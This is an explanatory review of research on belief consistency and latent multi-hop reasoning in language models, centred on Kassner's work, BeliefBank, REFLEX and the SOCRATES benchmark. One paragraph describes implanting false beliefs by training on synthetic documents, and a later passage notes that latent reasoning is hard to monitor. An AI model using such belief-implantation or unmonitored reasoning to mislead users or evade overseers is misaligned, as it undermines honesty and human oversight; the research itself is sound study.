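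Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, studied the narrower problem of how a model's answer probabilities change when it answers the same question repeatedly with its earlier answers in view. The probabilities drift at first and then settle. Further training greatly reduced this drift without lowering accuracy.

Outside solvers are also still in use. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a method similar to BeliefBank, in which a solver checks after each new answer whether all the answers so far can be true together. If they can't, it identifies a group of conflicting answers. The check uses no weights, so it locates a contradiction but doesn't determine which answer is best to give up.

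A consistent set of beliefs can still be false, wherever the repair takes place. REFLEX's model correctly classified as false the statement that river deltas can always provide fresh water, but it classified as true two false statements, that a delta is a kind of reservoir and that reservoirs can always provide fresh water. The solver made the three answers consistent by changing the only correct one.

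Training can produce the same result on a larger scale. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers trained models on artificial documents that presented false claims as fact. They found that agreement among the documents and direct repetition of a claim did more to implant it than how credible the sources seemed. A consistency check would probably correct little in such a model, because its false beliefs would support each other.

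### Whether current models have coherent beliefs

Recent studies mostly ask models for probabilities instead of a plain "yes" or "no". In April 2025, Freedman and Toni concluded in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* that the models of the time lacked coherent probabilistic beliefs. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared models from five families and found that the larger and more capable ones came closer to following Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence.

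The strongest evidence for coherent beliefs comes from Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked 16 questions about the same uncertain fact. Some asked for a probability, while others asked for a decision or offered a bet. They used the answers to some questions to estimate a single number between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, and then used this number to predict the other answers. For a yes-or-no decision, the formula was:

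logit P(yes) = a + b × logit(z), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here z is the degree of belief, and a and b are numbers fitted to each question.

For highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. Smolin and Wilder treat each answer as an imperfect reflection of a belief, whereas Kassner treats each "yes" as a belief in its own right. Their result shows that a strong model's answers about one uncertain fact fit together well. REFLEX tests whether a model's beliefs about different facts fit together, which Smolin and Wilder's result doesn't show.

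*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' beliefs were seldom exactly coherent, but that small adjustments were usually enough to make them so. Finding these adjustments resembles the MaxSAT approach of looking for the smallest repair, but with probabilities instead of true and false.

Greater coherence doesn't always improve results. In *LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues compared several ways for a model to take in new evidence. Some followed Bayes' theorem almost exactly, but others that departed from it often did better on practical tasks. The researchers attribute this to the models' inaccurate initial beliefs about the world, since reasoning correctly from those beliefs can make the models' errors worse.

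Coherence also depends on whether the questions are asked in the same conversation. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that stronger models mostly follow the basic rules of probability within one dialogue but often break them across separate ones. For example, they may give different probabilities to two descriptions of the same event. Within a dialogue, the model's earlier answers are part of its input, much like the reminders in BeliefBank, but a separate conversation doesn't include them unless an outside memory supplies them.

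## Research at Google DeepMind on reasoning without written steps

At Google DeepMind, Kassner moved from checking a model's answers to studying how the model reaches them. Her 2020 experiment in Munich found that small networks had difficulty combining two facts. She returned to that problem with much larger models in two papers led by Sohee Yang, and advised on a third paper about the reasoning that models write down.

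### Two hops inside the network

A model that completes "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" with "Lula" may have first recalled the bridge entity, Stevie Wonder. It might also have stored the whole fact separately, or produced a name that often appears near the song's title. The difference affects how the model can be corrected. If it works out combined facts from simple ones, changing a simple fact should also change whatever follows from it, but if it stores them separately, an editor has to find and change each one.

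Yang and colleagues looked for the two hops in LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They built 45,595 test prompts from the open database Wikidata, covering 52 types such as "mother of song's singer".

To measure the first hop, they used the fact that a model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a vector for every token. Normally the model converts only the last layer's vectors into probabilities for the next token. Yang and colleagues applied the same conversion at every layer. They took the vector at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and calculated how strongly it pointed to the first token of "Stevie Wonder":

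recall(x) = log softmax(LayerNorm(x) × W)["Stevie"]

Here x is the vector, LayerNorm rescales it, W turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

They then compared this recall score with the score for a changed prompt, which replaced either the song ("the singer of 'Thriller'") or the relation ("a plagiarist of 'Superstition'"). If the model works out who the singer is, the score for Stevie Wonder should be higher with the original prompt. By chance, it would be higher half the time.

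For the second hop, they compared the model's predictions for the full prompt with its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is":

consistency = −½ [H(p₁, p₂) + H(p₂, p₁)], where H(p, q) = −Σ qᵢ log pᵢ

The probabilities p₁ and p₂ are those the model gives to every possible next token after the short and the full prompt. A higher score means that the two sets are more alike. Yang and colleagues then adjusted the vector inside the model:

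x′ = x + α∇recall(x)

The gradient, ∇recall(x), is the direction that raises the recall of Stevie Wonder fastest, and α is the size of the adjustment. If consistency began to rise as α increased from zero, they counted this as evidence of the second hop. Chance was again 50 per cent, which they confirmed with an untrained network. They measured consistency rather than checking for "Lula" because a model may have stored the wrong name for Stevie Wonder's mother. If it gives the same wrong name after both prompts, it may still have taken both hops.

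The table gives the share of prompts that passed each test, at the layer with the best result.

| Test | 7 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, compared with a different song or other name | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First hop, compared with a different relation | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% |

The comparison with a different relation is the stricter test of the first hop. Both prompts contain "Superstition", so a simple association between the song and its singer can't explain the difference. Model size also helped most on this comparison. The smallest model's 71 per cent is less impressive than it looks because it comes from the last layer, where recall is too late to affect the answer. The words that follow can draw only on earlier layers.

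The second hop was only moderately above chance and didn't improve with model size. Yang and colleagues suggest that the design of current models or the way developers train them may be the cause, but they didn't test either explanation. They note that the result fits a 2023 finding by Ofir Press and others that larger models improved faster on single facts than on combinations of them. The measurement may also be responsible, because it follows one route through one layer at a time and can miss reasoning spread over several layers. The researchers therefore say their figures may be a lower bound.

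In the smallest model, 46 per cent of prompts passed both tests when the comparison used a different name, and 38 per cent when it used a different relation. Chance would give 25 per cent. If the two results were independent, the separate rates for the two hops would give about 45 per cent (0.71 × 0.64). This is a rough check, because the two rates peak in different layers, but it suggests that prompts that passed one test were hardly more likely than others to pass the second.

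The averages also hide large differences between types of prompt. For questions about the national anthem of a country identified by its leader, between 66 and 82 per cent of prompts passed both tests, depending on the model and the comparison. Up to 12 of the 52 types reached 64 per cent, which the researchers treated as strong evidence. (The paper's introduction describes these types as passing in more than 80 per cent of cases. In fact the threshold was 0.8 × 0.8, or 80 per cent for each hop.)

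### The shortcut objection

A model can answer a two-hop question correctly without taking both hops if its training text often mentions the first and last entities together, because it can then link them directly. Kassner had already worked on this problem with single facts. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2022) examined whether a model asked for Barack Obama's birthplace names the place that appears most often with Obama.

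The direct way to find out would be to change how often the names appear together in the training text and train the model again, but that was too expensive. Elazar and colleagues instead estimated the effect from existing models and their training text, using a standard formula from causal statistics:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

The term do(X) means setting X deliberately instead of observing it. Here X is whether an answer is the one that appears most often with the subject, and Y is whether the model gives that answer. Z is how often the subject and answer appear together, grouped into five bands. Comparing cases within a band separates the effect of ranking first from the effect of appearing often with the subject. For example, Apple appeared in 269 sentences with the Safari browser and Google in 256, so the counts are nearly equal but only Apple ranks first.

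The researchers also wrote 194 templates that keep the type of answer but change the meaning, such as "X was sold to Y" in place of "X is a product of Y". A model that ignores the relation will tend to give the same answer to both. The researchers tested 32 models from the BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT families and compared three possible influences.

| What might drive the prediction | Effect in BERT-base (points) | Effect in BERT-large (points) |
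|---|---|---|
| The exact sentence appeared in the training text | 2.95 | 4.14 |
| The answer is the one most common with this wording | 12.42 | 9.27 |
| The answer is the one most common with this subject | 18.54 | 19.81 |

The association between subject and answer had the largest effect. Elazar and colleagues interpret the figure for BERT-base as the share of predictions based on this association, but it is a difference between two probabilities. It also depends on the assumption that they accounted for everything that affects both the word counts and the predictions, which nobody can verify from the data alone. Relying on associations is sometimes sensible, such as guessing that someone with an Italian name was born in Italy when the training text doesn't give the birthplace. In this study, however, the facts came from a database based on Wikipedia, which was part of the training text.

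### SOCRATES

In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) introduced SOCRATES ("shortcut-free latent reasoning"), a test that removes, as far as possible, associations that let a model answer without the intermediate step. They illustrate the problem with a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The year is 1984 and the host was the United States, but Johansson is American, so a model could get the answer right without working out the year.

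The researchers began with about 100,000 questions made from pairs of Wikidata facts. They then removed every question whose first and last entities appeared together, under any of their known names, in any of about 4.8 billion documents from six public sets of training text. These documents stood in for the training text of models such as GPT-4o, which is secret, so the researchers can't guarantee that every association is gone. As a further check, they searched for the pairs on Google and found that the strong results for some types of question remained.

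Names can also reveal the bridge, as "University of Washington" suggests the United States. The researchers therefore had two other models guess the country from the name alone and dropped the questions where either was right. Natalie Portman stayed in because neither model guessed that she was born in Israel. The researchers also reduced the number of questions about years, which far outnumbered the rest. The final set has 7,232 questions of 17 types.

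They score a model by its latent composability, which is how often it can combine two facts that it gets right separately:

latent composability = (questions where both facts and the combination are right) / (questions where both facts are right)

The model has to answer directly. If it writes "1984, United States", the question doesn't count, because the model has written out the bridge. A question also doesn't count if the model gets it right when "the person" replaces the name, because it may be guessing. These rules remove only correct answers to the combined question, so they can only lower a score.

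The researchers tested 41 models from nine families. The two best were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

| Bridge entity | Questions in the set | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All types, including city and university | 7,232 | 8.4% | 7.6% |

The overall scores are low mainly because the bridge is a year in 96 per cent of the questions. The same models would have scored much higher overall on a set with more countries, so the separate results for each type of bridge are more informative. The result for countries is based on far fewer questions, but it is too high to dismiss as luck.

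Average scores were about three times as high on a similar set that had not been filtered to remove shortcuts. Yang and colleagues also checked an earlier set of two-hop questions about celebrities and found that 85 per cent of its pairs of first and last entities appeared together in a single public collection of training text.

The researchers suspect that models do better with countries because training text more often presents facts about a country together. In an experiment on a smaller model, Mistral 7B, they copied the vector at the end of a phrase such as "the year Scarlett Johansson was born" into a different prompt and checked whether the model then produced the bridge. It did so more often for countries than for years. This suggests that Mistral 7B often fails at the first hop when the bridge is a year, whereas the first hop was the stronger of the two in LLaMA-2.

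The clearest evidence against shortcuts comes from OLMo 7B, whose developers published all its training text in order. The researchers could therefore confirm that the first and last entities had never appeared together in the text it had trained on. They tracked 110 questions for which the model learned both facts at some point and was unlikely to be guessing. It answered 13 of the combined questions correctly at some stage, and in 12 of these cases it had learned the separate facts first. A small model can therefore combine facts that appeared only separately in its training text, though it rarely does.

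GPT-4o combined 92.8 per cent of the facts it had right when it could write out the steps, known as chain of thought, and 7.6 per cent when it could not. The type of bridge also made much less difference with chain of thought. Increasing model size improved chain-of-thought reasoning much more than latent reasoning. Yang and colleagues think chain of thought helps mainly because the model writes down the bridge. Once "1984" is in the text, the model only has to answer a question about a single fact.

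### When written reasoning goes wrong

Written steps help only if the model can recognise and abandon bad ones. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, can do this. Kassner took part only as an adviser, according to a note in the paper.

The main tests used five versions of DeepSeek's R1-Distill, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and 2,064 questions in mathematics, science and programming. The researchers prepared four types of unhelpful thought. The examples below are for a question about the value of a polynomial p at 8.

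| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Uninformative | General remarks about working step by step, with no content |
| Irrelevant | Reasoning about photosynthesis |
| Misdirecting | A calculation of p(6) instead of p(8) |
| Incorrect | An attempt at p(8) that gives 1/9 instead of 3/56 |

When the researchers asked the models whether a thought was unhelpful, most recognised the first three types well, and larger models did better. All of them were poor at spotting incorrect thoughts. They were much better at solving the questions than at judging a wrong solution they were given.

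Yang and colleagues then placed the same thoughts at the start of the models' own reasoning and let them continue. Accuracy fell for all four types, in the worst case by 92 per cent of its original level. Irrelevant thoughts were among those that reduced accuracy most, even though the models had identified them almost perfectly. The two tasks aren't quite equivalent, however, because only the first included instructions on what kind of fault to look for.

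Larger models recovered less well from short irrelevant thoughts, after which the smallest R1-Distill model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest. Two other model families showed a similar pattern. The researchers read 30 of the largest model's failures. In 28, the model had continued with the irrelevant topic. In 29, it had stopped at least once to reconsider, but only to check details within the wrong problem. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped most with incorrect thoughts and full-length misdirecting ones, but accuracy still reached only about half its normal level. The smallest models were also the most robust in the paper's safety experiment.

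The inserted thoughts were artificial, so the results don't show how often models go wrong this way on their own. The researchers also couldn't test leading commercial models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, because users had no access to their full reasoning.

### Her stated views

In the outlook of her September 2024 thesis, Kassner hopes that models will generalise from any fact they learn and fit it into one coherent system of beliefs. For example, a model that learned something in English should be able to answer questions about it in every other language. BeliefBank and REFLEX sought coherence using programs outside the model, but she hopes that the model itself will achieve it.

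But she writes that relying only on latent knowledge and reasoning "proves insufficient at present". For now, she favours methods that make a model reason explicitly, such as chain of thought, or give it outside information, such as retrieval. She is also enthusiastic about agents, systems that let a model use tools and act on what it finds. The SOCRATES results, which followed within months, support her caution about latent reasoning.

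Kassner's homepage describes her research interests but contains no statement on AI risk or governance. Neither does her Underline profile, where the only talk is about the 2024 paper that uses Stevie Wonder and similar examples. In its introduction, SOCRATES gives safety as one reason to study latent reasoning, which is less visible than written reasoning and hard to monitor. The paper has five authors, so this is weak evidence of Kassner's personal views.

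### Later work

In March 2026, Kassner's ACL Anthology page listed no papers from that year, but most of the year's conferences were still to come. Other researchers have continued to work on the same problem.

In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) trained Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on new facts and tested whether it could draw conclusions from them. For example, a model that has learned that dogs are mammals and that mammals are warm-blooded should conclude that dogs are warm-blooded. They first trained the model on examples of useful reasoning from another model. They then had it practise on questions and rewarded correct answers, so it learned to write out relevant facts before answering.

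On two-fact conclusions of this kind, the trained model did about as well as a model with all the facts in its prompt. It also did well on a second set of facts not used in the reasoning practice. The main alternative, adding the missing conclusions to the training text, helped only with the facts it covered. These results support the explanation in SOCRATES that writing down the intermediate fact is what helps. Doing so makes latent reasoning less necessary, but the results don't show that the model has become better at it.

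Written reasoning was less useful for reversing a single fact, such as finding a fictional celebrity's name from a description when the training text had always given the name first. No intermediate fact leads to the answer, so the model has to generate possible names and check each one. Chaudhry and colleagues found that this worked better than answering directly, but much worse than having the facts in the prompt, because the model often made mistakes when checking.

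Latent reasoning has improved since Kassner's studies. A post on Nanda's page at the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, reports that OpenAI's Astra can do 7.2 successive steps of arithmetic in a single pass through the network, without writing anything down, compared with 4.1 for the next best models. The odds of Astra completing a reasoning task without chain of thought were 8.6 times those of Anthropic's Fable 5.1. SOCRATES tested only two hops, because Kassner and her co-authors expected that models might fail completely on longer chains. Arithmetic doesn't require a model to recall facts about people or years, so the new results don't show whether the gap between countries and years has closed. But they make the low SOCRATES scores a poor guide to how much current models can work out without written steps.
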